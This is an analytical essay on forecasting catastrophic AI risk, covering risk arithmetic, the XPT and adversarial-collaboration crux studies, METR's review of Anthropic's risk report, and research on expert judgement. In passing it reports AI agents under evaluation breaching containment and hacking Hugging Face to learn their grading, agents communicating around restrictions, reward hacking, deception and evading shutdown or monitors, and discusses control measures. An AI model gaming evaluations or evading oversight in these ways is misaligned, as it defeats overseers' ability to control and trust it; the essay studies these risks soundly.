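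Many sceptics would reply that the distance can't be measured in doublings because current AI lacks something essential. They may be right. But if AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, its date is uncertain, not necessarily late, since someone could have the idea next year or in 2080. A sceptic who reasons this way should spread the probability of AGI over many decades, including a little over the next few years.

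The way AI systems learn can change quickly, as Ng's own evidence shows. He supported his view by pointing out, accurately at the time, that almost all the value of deep learning still came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled. Today's leading models, however, get most of their knowledge by predicting unlabelled text.

He was also talking partly about sentience. At Stanford he said there was no clear path to sentient AI, and that it might take hundreds or thousands of years. But AI could be dangerous without being sentient, because a machine that felt nothing could still pursue the wrong goal very effectively. Dafoe and Russell trace the danger to the "unpredictability and potential irreversibility" of deploying a system more intelligent than the people who set its goals.

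### Risk by a date

The chance of catastrophe depends on whether human-level AI arrives and on what happens if it does:

Risk by a date = probability that human-level AI arrives by then × conditional risk

This counts any catastrophe that such AI causes, even if it happens after the date. Suppose two people agree that the conditional risk is 10%, but one is sceptical about progress and the other is optimistic.

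| | Human-level AI by 2035 | Risk by 2035 | Human-level AI by 2100 | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 5% | 0.5% | 75% | 7.5% |
| Optimist about progress | 60% | 6% | 95% | 9.5% |

The optimist's risk figure for 2035 is 12 times the sceptic's, but the figure for 2100 is only about 1.3 times as high. Their disagreement therefore matters a lot to a government deciding what to require of AI companies in the next five years, but much less to parents wondering whether a child born in 2026, who would be 74 in 2100, will face a catastrophe.

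The limits of current AI are mainly evidence about the 2035 column. Slow progress alone makes the risk low for the whole century only if human-level AI is very unlikely to arrive by 2100. With a conditional risk of 10%, its chance of arriving by then must be below 10% to keep the total risk below 1%. The 20 fellows who told Etzioni "never" might accept that, but many of the 54 who answered "more than 25 years" probably would not.

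The formula leaves out catastrophes from weaker systems, so it gives a slightly low figure for anyone who takes those seriously.

### What if preparation lowers the risk?

If the conditional risk is 10% for AI built in 2030, it could be lower for AI built in 2080. With another fifty years, researchers could find better ways to control AI systems, and governments could train inspectors and negotiate treaties. Companies could also learn from accidents with weaker systems while the damage is still small enough to repair.

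Suppose the risk is 10% if human-level AI arrives by 2035 and 5% if it arrives later. The sceptic gives a 5% chance that it arrives by 2035 and a 70% chance that it arrives later, so the sceptic's total risk is 5% × 10% + 70% × 5% = 4%. The table shows how the total changes with other values.

| Conditional risk if AI arrives after 2035 | Sceptic's risk by 2100 | Optimist's risk by 2100 | Ratio |
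|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5% | 9.5% | 1.3 |
| 5% | 4% | 7.75% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 1.2% | 6.35% | 5.3 |

If preparation works very well, slow progress makes the century much safer. A sceptic who expects the conditional risk to fall to 1% can reasonably call the long-term risk low, at least compared with the optimist's estimate. The two could disagree only about the speed of AI progress and still reach very different estimates of the risk for 2100.

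But the conditional risk falls only if people use the extra decades to prepare. If everyone takes slow progress as a reason to put off the work, the sceptic's risk will stay near 7.5%. So the sceptic can't rely on long preparation to make AI safe and also conclude that nobody needs to prepare yet, unless the necessary work will happen anyway. Some of it probably will, because companies have to fix unreliable products to sell them.

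Delay could also increase the risk. Computing power will probably be cheaper in 2080, so many more groups, including careless ones, may be able to build human-level AI. If the later conditional risk rose to 15%, the sceptic's total would be 11% and the optimist's 11.25%, so the speed of progress would hardly affect the total risk.

### Is it safe to wait?

Waiting to prepare for human-level AI is safe if a clear warning comes early enough. Suppose preparation takes 25 years and the first clear signs appear 10 years before human-level AI. People who wait for those signs before preparing will finish 15 years late, whether the AI arrives in 2045 or 2095.

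Some people who expect human-level AI to be far off still argue for preparing early. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) predicts human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to, but it argues for more research immediately because a good outcome would probably take several decades of research and coordination. Russell makes a similar point with an asteroid. If astronomers found one on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would say it was too soon to start work on it.

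The asteroid is easier to prepare for than advanced AI, because astronomers could calculate its path and engineers would know what they had to deflect. People who work early on AI safety may be preparing for a machine that nobody builds. Researchers in the 1980s who wanted to make advanced AI safe might have studied expert systems, which follow handwritten rules, and little of that work would help with a language model today. Money spent on the wrong design also can't be spent on existing problems, which was part of Ng's complaint about jobs.

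Some early work is still relevant, though. In 2016 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and others wrote a paper on AI safety that used an office cleaning robot as its running example. They warned that a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its vision. The most capable systems today are very different from that robot, but they can go wrong in the same way. In 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents under evaluation got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them, as Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) recount in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*.

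It may make sense to start some kinds of preparation much earlier than others. A method for reading a model's internal reasoning depends on how that model works, so it may be useless for the model's successors. A treaty or an inspection agency depends much less on a model's design and can take decades to set up.

There may also be no clear warning. Yudkowsky's comparison with a fire alarm suggests that he expects none that everyone accepts. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and says it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. If so, researchers may be unable to tell whether a given year is harmless or the last one in which preparation could start in time.

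Christiano's change of mind is worrying. He had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026 he said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He joined OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to help reduce that risk. He may be wrong, but if he is right, even an expert who had spent a decade on the problem got very little notice.

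### Why control might stay feasible

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risk to stay manageable for a different reason. They think AI will spread slowly through the economy, giving people time to adapt, and that people will still be able to control AI as it improves. In the formula, this is an argument for a low conditional risk, so it does not depend on human-level AI being far away.

*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes a system's capability from its power, meaning what it can change in the world. A highly capable system that can't move money, run code outside a sealed computer or give orders has little power, and people decide how much to grant it. The paper predicts that they will grant it gradually. An AI would have to prove itself on small tasks before anyone let it run a factory, and one that took instructions to absurd extremes of literalness would fail long before then. For example,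 if an AI stole paperclips because it was told to get them as cheaply as possible, its owner would not give it a bigger budget.

They also argue that control doesn't require perfectly aligned AI, meaning AI whose goals reliably match those of its makers. Operators can give a system only the permissions it needs, monitor what it does, and install fail-safes that stop it when something goes wrong. Engineers already protect power stations and computer networks in these ways. Other AI systems can help with the monitoring.

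A critic would answer that a deceptive system might behave well on every small task until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. People who worry more doubt that developers can detect deception by a system more capable than themselves.

The Hugging Face incident is an early test of their view. Containment failed at a leading company, and the agents used power that nobody had meant to give them. Agents also communicated through an old wiki despite restrictions, which counts against relying on limited permissions. But OpenAI found out and paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, and Cotra reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some training to improve safety. Narayanan and Kapoor expect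 this kind of correction.

They describe their position on such incidents as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. Many safety researchers see the incidents mainly as a failure of alignment, and they expect alignment to become harder as agents learn to hide their reasoning. Better containment could have stopped this attack, but it is less clear whether containment will keep improving as fast as the agents do, especially while companies are competing to give them more to do.

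### Evan Hubinger's two estimates

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks that current AI models pose a low risk but that there is more than a 10% chance AI will kill all humans within the next decade. He gave that estimate on September 9, 2026, in support of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned over the danger. The resignation and the reaction to it brought a surge of public attention to AI risk, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter.

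The estimates are consistent because they are about different systems. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger worries increasingly capable AI could eventually improve itself until it threatens human existence. He wrote that Anthropic was making a sincere effort but still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence. More tests showing that today's models are safe would not give Anthropic such a plan.

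However, Hubinger's estimate depends on fast progress. If we ignore extinction caused by weaker systems, someone who gives human-level AI an 80% chance of arriving within the decade must put the risk of extinction, if it arrives, at 12.5% or more to reach his figure. At a 50% chance of arrival, that conditional risk must be at least 20%. At the sceptic's 5%, even certain extinction would give a total risk of only 5%, which is still too low. A sceptic can therefore reject Hubinger's estimate without knowing anything about alignment, but that doesn't settle the risk over the rest of the century.

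Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to putting any number on the risk. Gold argues that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science will assume it is an expert estimate, but no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. This is a fair warning about the precision of Hubinger's figure, and it applies equally to a confident estimate of 0.1%. No technology has ever wiped out humanity, which could be a reason to start from a low estimate, but no earlier technology has matched human intelligence.

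Like Hubinger, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, another frontier company, has given a figure for the risk. He put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Some of the current and former researchers in the same video project worried mainly about future models that could improve themselves with little human help.

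### METR's reason for agreeing

A low risk rating for current models can rest on several reasons, some of which stay valid longer than others. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its own models as low. Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

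Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring looked weaker than the published evidence suggested.

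The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed parts of it, but did neither.

If the risk is low only because current models have limited capability, it can rise as models become more capable. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if it is able to, is inclined to, and gets past the safeguards. If there is a 1% chance that the model is able to, a 20% chance that an able model is inclined to, and a 50% chance that the safeguards then fail, the risk is 0.1%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to and the other two probabilities stay the same, the risk is 5%, which is 50 times as high.

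Anthropic can't preserve a model's inability to do harm while making the model more capable, so it could lose that source of safety without making a mistake, just by succeeding at its business. Safeguards and alignment can weaken too, since a more capable model may be better at evading a monitor, but the company can work on them to keep up.

Poor reliability may offer similar temporary protection. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that AI agents are too unreliable to take over now, but that the gap between what they can do and what they do dependably "won't stay open forever". He compares them with Waymo's cars, which started in suburban areas of Phoenix with new roads, good weather and safety drivers. By June 2026 the cars had driven more than 270 million driverless miles, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Skorburg worries less about a takeover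 than about the slower harm that may follow as people rebuild their work around AI.

How long limited capability keeps risk low depends on how fast AI improves. Someone who expects slow progress can rely on it for longer, though not indefinitely. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from the company's summer 2025 models to be "very low, but not fully negligible". A year later the rating had risen to "low". Two verbal ratings aren't enough to tell how fast the risk is rising, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that dangerous abilities and tendencies might appear suddenly as models grow.

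In November METR published a second review, of the report's section on AI that automates AI research, this time with extensive access to non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of July 15 had been low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

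## Do short-term forecasts explain or change long-term risk estimates?

Someone deciding whose forecasts for 2100 to trust could start by checking how accurate their forecasts for 2025 were. This is possible with the XPT because its participants forecast, in 2022, both the chance of catastrophe this century and events that have since happened.

### Were the accurate forecasters more worried?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions, then compared the groups' median estimates of each risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

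With at most 169 participants, a correlation must reach about 0.15 in either direction to be unlikely to arise by chance. A correlation of 0.15 would account for only about 2% of the variation in risk estimates, so the result is evidence against a strong link between people's forecasting scores and their risk estimates. It is weaker evidence about forecasting skill itself, which 38 questions measure imprecisely. If scores had a correlation of only 0.5 with true skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would show up as 0.15, which the study could easily miss.

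Someone worried about AI might object that accuracy on hydrogen prices is irrelevant. The experts, who gave higher risk estimates, did better on the AI questions, but this is only slight evidence in their favour because those results mostly reflect a single surprise. Many more XPT questions will resolve in 2030, and the results will show whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about the long term.

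### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The XPT's experts and superforecasters often agreed about the near future of AI but disagreed about extinction. In April and May 2023 the institute ran a follow-up study to find out why, using adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (March 2024), gives the full account. The journal *Risk Analysis* published their article on the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025, but the opinions in it date from the weeks after GPT-4 came out.

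In the XPT, the 11 sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 people in the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the team expected them to give a risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of them. Because the team picked people who disagreed, the study can't show how common either view is.

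Its definition of existential catastrophe was also unusually narrow. Humanity had to go extinct, or collapse so badly that its population stayed below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. A future in which AI ruled over billions of people would not count. But the definition explains only part of the disagreement. When the team asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median answer was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

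Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. Participants read background material, argued on a private forum, and had a call every two weeks with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarise the other's view. By the end, both groups could state the other side's best arguments much as that side would.

Both groups' estimates still barely moved. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring. So the disagreement doesn't seem to come mainly from people misunderstanding each other.

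### How the team scored a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger disagreement. The team and the participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. The team turned the 33 most promising ideas into questions to forecast in about ten minutes each, and asked for about an hour's work on each of four questions.

For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 if the answer was "yes". The team then worked out the risk after a "no", since the two must average to the person's overall estimate:

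Overall risk = (chance of "yes" × risk if "yes") + (chance of "no" × risk if "no")

A question's score is the share of a person's uncertainty about catastrophe that its answer would remove on average. Questions score well if their answers are hard to predict and would change the person's estimate a lot. A question that settled whether AI would cause a catastrophe would score 100%. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 20% and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her estimate would rise to 28% if this happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. That question scores only 2.1%, but Rosenberg and colleagues found that few questions scored higher in the concerned group.

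The table gives the median answers to five of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so a row doesn't describe any one person's beliefs.

| Question, to resolve by 2030 | Chance of "yes" (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned group's risk if "yes" / "no" | Sceptics' risk if "yes" / "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
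| Three of five named alignment researchers say their risk estimate has halved | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

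Among the questions resolving by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Learning that alignment researchers had become much less worried would greatly change the concerned group's estimates but leave the median sceptic's unchanged. Some often-debated questions, such as whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year until 2030, made no difference to the median participant in either group.

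### One crux, step by step

The METR question did the most to bring the two groups' views closer together. Counting its quick and longer versions together, it was the most useful question for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. The pair in the middle of the ranking were two people the study calls Blake and Yael.

| | Risk now | Chance of "yes" | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" |
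|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 0.2% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap between them | 22.7 points | | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

If METR finds these abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more than they do now, because Yael's estimate will rise by almost eight points while Blake's hardly changes. If it doesn't, they will disagree less. To find the average, the team combined their two forecasts of a "yes" into one of 22.2%, using the geometric mean of their odds:

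Expected gap = 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

The best crux the study found would narrow the median pair's gap of nearly 23 percentage points by about one point. Rosenberg and colleagues report a slightly larger reduction, 5.35% or about 1.2 points, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

Even that point depends on how the team combined the forecasts. With Yael's own 31.5% chance of a "yes", the expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as today's. People with consistent beliefs don't expect their own risk estimate to change on average, because a person who expected to be less worried in 2030 should be less worried already. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake thinks a "yes" is less likely than Yael does, and the team used a probability between theirs.

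The answer to the same question would reduce disagreement more for some other pairs. It would remove 23% of the disagreement between Flint, a sceptic whose estimate was 1.1%, and Riley, a concerned participant whose estimate was 30%. A few pairs would disagree more than before.

The forecasts were inconsistent. The team asked twice how likely existential catastrophe would be if, by 2030, there had been a pair of incidents in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people. The median estimate among concerned participants was 37% after ten minutes' thought. After about an hour, it was 17%, below the group's starting estimate, perhaps because such disasters would frighten governments into acting. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates that spring because of how policymakers and the public were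 responding.

### Have any of the cruxes resolved?

The METR question stays open until December 31, 2030, and resolves "yes" only if METR or a similar group concludes that leading models have all three abilities outside a test environment. The hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is relevant, and *Ajeya Cotra* (Patel, 2026), the episode of Patel's podcast about the incident, includes the line "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". But one break-in doesn't establish that leading models have all three abilities. People may also dispute the result. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that a version of the shutdown criterion is much harder to meet than the others for a model that needs specialised hardware.

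The question about alignment researchers looks unlikely to resolve "yes" soon. Paul Christiano is one of the five researchers it names. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a November interview, he gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. The question could still resolve "yes" without him, since it needs only three of the five. A "no" would move the two groups further apart. Riley's estimate would rise from 30% to about 34%, while that of Claire, a sceptic who put the risk at one in a billion, would not change.

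The proofs of 2026 may already have settled the question about novel mathematics. By the participants' own account, this should hardly change their risk estimates. The median concerned participant would have put the risk at 20% after a "yes" and 24% after a "no", and the sceptics' two figures were almost identical. AI's progress in mathematics was one of the field's biggest surprises since 2023, but neither group had based its view of the risk on whether AI would produce novel mathematics.

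### What they disagreed about after 2030

Both groups thought very capable AI was likely by 2100. The sceptics' median estimate was a 90% chance that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by then, and the concerned group's was 88%. Dividing each group's final risk estimate by these figures gives the risk if such AI is developed, which is roughly 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. Almost all of their disagreement was therefore about what happens once such AI exists.

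The two groups disagreed partly about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics thought that the last few per cent of tasks might need people for a long time, as has happened with driverless cars, and that AI's physical skills would lag behind its thinking. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

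The two groups were much closer when the team asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in average wellbeing.

| When AI causes a bad outcome | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Forecasts for the year 3000 are unreliable, as many participants said of their own, but they show that some of the sceptics' optimism about this century came from expecting the danger later. One sceptic, called James in the study, said his view would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

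They also disagreed about what goals AI would have. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. For people using AI to cause extinction, the concerned group's estimate was 0.5%, about 17 times the sceptics' 0.03%. Concerned participants argued that an AI with almost any goal could benefit from taking resources that people need. Sceptics replied that an AI might be indifferent to people, and that theoretical arguments show that such behaviour is possible, but not that it is likely.

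Economic growth was a poor way to settle the disagreement about risk. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. But of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight of lower risk, and four of neither. Some thought it would mean that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others that dangerous AI was close.

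University College London's 2024 survey also linked long-run beliefs to worry. O'Donovan and colleagues reported that 5% of researchers who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. These figures probably cover existential risk alone, because the share of all respondents who named either worry was too high to be consistent with them.

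The survey shows only that these opinions are correlated. It didn't define AGI, and 95% of the researchers who believed AGI is coming named some other worry. They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so this belief doesn't reliably make researchers cautious. They worried more about privacy too, which has no obvious connection with AGI.

### How much do people change their minds?

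In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the same members of LEAP, the institute's standing panel, estimated how much AI would matter by 2040. They used a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 74% of the participants gave a second answer within one point of their first, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than a point.

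Those are small changes for nine months in which coding agents improved enough to change Karpathy's mind. Some of the individual movement is probably noise, since people rarely give the same answer twice, and that may be why so many moved down. The averages are more informative. The superforecasters' average moved almost twice as far as the experts', as we would expect if the superforecasters had been underestimating AI by more. But the question was about impact, and someone can expect AI to have more impact without thinking it more dangerous.

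Patel recorded a more recent disagreement in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation published on November 27. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed whether AI will soon improve itself explosively without more chips. Erdil put the chance at 10% to 20% over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

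They agreed about much of what to do, although Patel had expected a debate. Both thought it unwise to antagonise China if a global treaty might be necessary, and both thought a serious plan was needed even at the lower probability. Several of the sceptics in the 2023 study reasoned similarly. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of most people dying.

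Although Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on some points, Erdil thought it was too early to pause AI development. Kokotajlo thought people would probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless companies slowed down substantially.

Unlike Blake and Yael, Kokotajlo and Erdil will soon have strong evidence about their main disagreement. If we take Kokotajlo's forecast of an explosion by late 2029 as 50% and Erdil's as 15%, an explosion by then would be 3.3 times as likely on Kokotajlo's view, and its absence would be 1.7 times as likely on Erdil's. Neither outcome would settle another disagreement they discussed, about how AI would treat people once it was far more capable than they are, and whether the good behaviour of most current models is evidence about this.

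### Why do risk estimates change so slowly?

One explanation is that people start from very different worldviews. In the 2023 study, both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics doubted that anything would wipe out a species that had lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants doubted that people would survive alongside something much smarter, given how many large animals died out after humans arrived.

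Sceptics saw extinction as requiring a series of events to all go wrong, while some concerned participants applied the same reasoning to survival, which they saw as requiring a series of events to all go right. If five events are needed and each has an independent 50% chance, all five will happen about 3% of the time. This reasoning puts the risk of extinction at about 3% if extinction needs all five events, and at about 97% if survival does. They can't learn from a better benchmark score which of these is the right way to think about the risk.

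This explains the size of the gap well, but "worldview" can easily become a label for any unexplained disagreement. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD about AI debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, is more specific. It breaks each side's case into premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals, so readers can see which ones are in dispute.

A second explanation is that people are right not to change their minds much. The years up to 2030 are a small part of the time until 2100, and a sceptic who already expects powerful AI would learn little about its goals from seeing it arrive early. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% also can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly argues that if people could expect a single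 crux question to settle most of a large disagreement, they would already disagree less.

That limit applies to what people expect beforehand, and they should still take into account a surprise such as AI's olympiad gold. Sceptics like James, who were reassured mainly because they thought the danger was centuries away, should have become more worried as AI kept advancing faster than expected. Those who were reassured because they saw no reason for AI to harm people had less cause to change their minds.

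One possible explanation is motivated reasoning. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that four months of discussion in the XPT should have changed the views of people who were weighing the evidence methodically. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when nobody could prove them wrong for decades. People strongly worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other participants were about the long term.

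The first of those findings is ambiguous, because anyone who sincerely thinks the danger is decades away would make the same forecasts. Overestimating how many others agree with you is more clearly an error, but it could come from spending time with like-minded colleagues. The worried participants in the 2023 study were not especially stubborn either, since all six who changed their estimates moved towards the sceptics.

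People also update slowly on subjects other than AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

The second explanation probably accounts for most of the small changes so far, and the first for why the groups began so far apart. Motivated reasoning is hard to rule out because a biased person and a well-reasoned one can both keep the same estimate until something surprises them. Participants in the 2023 study wrote down in advance how they would react, which gives us a way to tell the two apart. If METR has found nothing by the end of 2030, Yael's estimate should be about 19%, other things being equal. If Yael still says 23% and can't point to other bad news, bias will look much more likely.

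## How much weight should practitioners' judgements get?

Most of the forecasts in dispute won't resolve for years, so track records can't yet show whose judgement of AI to trust. Psychologists have studied, more generally, what kinds of experience make people's judgement reliable.

### When experience produces skill

Gary Klein studied fire commanders, who often sense that a building is about to collapse, while Daniel Kahneman studied how confident professionals go wrong. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well, but results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless. The two psychologists expected to disagree when they worked together, but found that they mostly agreed.

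*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concluded that experience produces skilled judgement under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable signs of what will happen, and people must have enough practice and feedback to learn those signs. Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions, and some could spot a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. Share traders don't meet the first, because any public information that reliably predicted a price would already have changed it.

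Someone can also be skilled at one part of a job and not another. Weather forecasters, for example, are better at predicting rain than hail. People's confidence is a poor guide to which parts they are skilled at, because it often depends on how well their information fits together rather than on how good that information is.

Kahneman and Klein thought long-term political forecasting was "simply impossible". They relied on a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had collected experts' forecasts for almost 20 years. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts barely beat a rule that gave each of three outcomes an equal chance, and lost to simple rules that extended recent trends. They did no better in their own fields than outside them. But they easily beat undergraduates, which popular accounts of the book usually leave out.

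Tetlock's main forecasts covered at most five years, so they couldn't show that longer forecasts are hopeless. Few studies have tested longer ones, partly because, as Open Philanthropy points out, old long-range forecasts are often too vague to score. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored some that were precise enough. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked which countries would declare within 5, 10 and 25 years that they had nuclear weapons. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change.

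On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for other well-informed people (zero is perfect). On borders, the two groups did about the same, with specialists scoring 0.097 and the others 0.092. The samples were tiny, with only 15 sets of answers from nuclear specialists, and Tetlock had chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. Still, the results suggest that expertise can improve forecasts as far as 25 years ahead on some questions but not on others.

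In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and reported that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. A 2026 report by Sarma and colleagues, drafted mostly by language models under human direction, still cited this finding.

The finding rests on a spreadsheet mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column Armstrong and Sotala used to identify experts seems to have recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on another method, such as a model. The inventor Ray Kurzweil therefore counted as an expert in some rows and a non-expert in others. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by profession, 54% of those from AGI researchers put human-level AI 10 to 25 years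 away, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers.

The mistake doesn't affect their other arguments. The predictions often differed by 50 years or more, so many of them must be wrong, and people who forecast AGI almost never get feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that needs only hard work and money, which people can often schedule, from progress that needs a new insight. One of their examples of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge found with Claude 14 years later, in November 2026.

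### From today's models to catastrophe

Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest giving practitioners different weight on different questions.

| Question | Reliable signs | Feedback | Other knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can a model do today? | Many | Minutes to days | Careful measurement, other people's work |
| What will it score on next year's benchmarks? | Some, while trends last | Yearly | Past trends, statistics, companies' plans |
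| When will human-level AI arrive? | Unknown | None before it arrives | Economics, energy, robotics, history of technology |
| Will AI cause a catastrophe? | Unknown | None, or too late | Security, biology, politics, how institutions fail |

Practitioners' judgements deserve the most weight on what current models can do, because practitioners see the results of their work with them every day. But they can misjudge effects they can't observe. The developers METR timed in 2025 thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. They could see whether their code worked, but not how long the same task would have taken without AI. An engineer's opinion of a model's code is therefore more reliable than their estimate of how much time it saves, and neither shows how well the model would help someone in another field, such as law.

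Benchmarks give clear feedback every year, but only to people who write down their forecasts and check them. Someone who has done that for years may forecast scores as well as someone who trains models. Staff at frontier companies have an advantage in forecasting the next few months, since they have already seen the next model.

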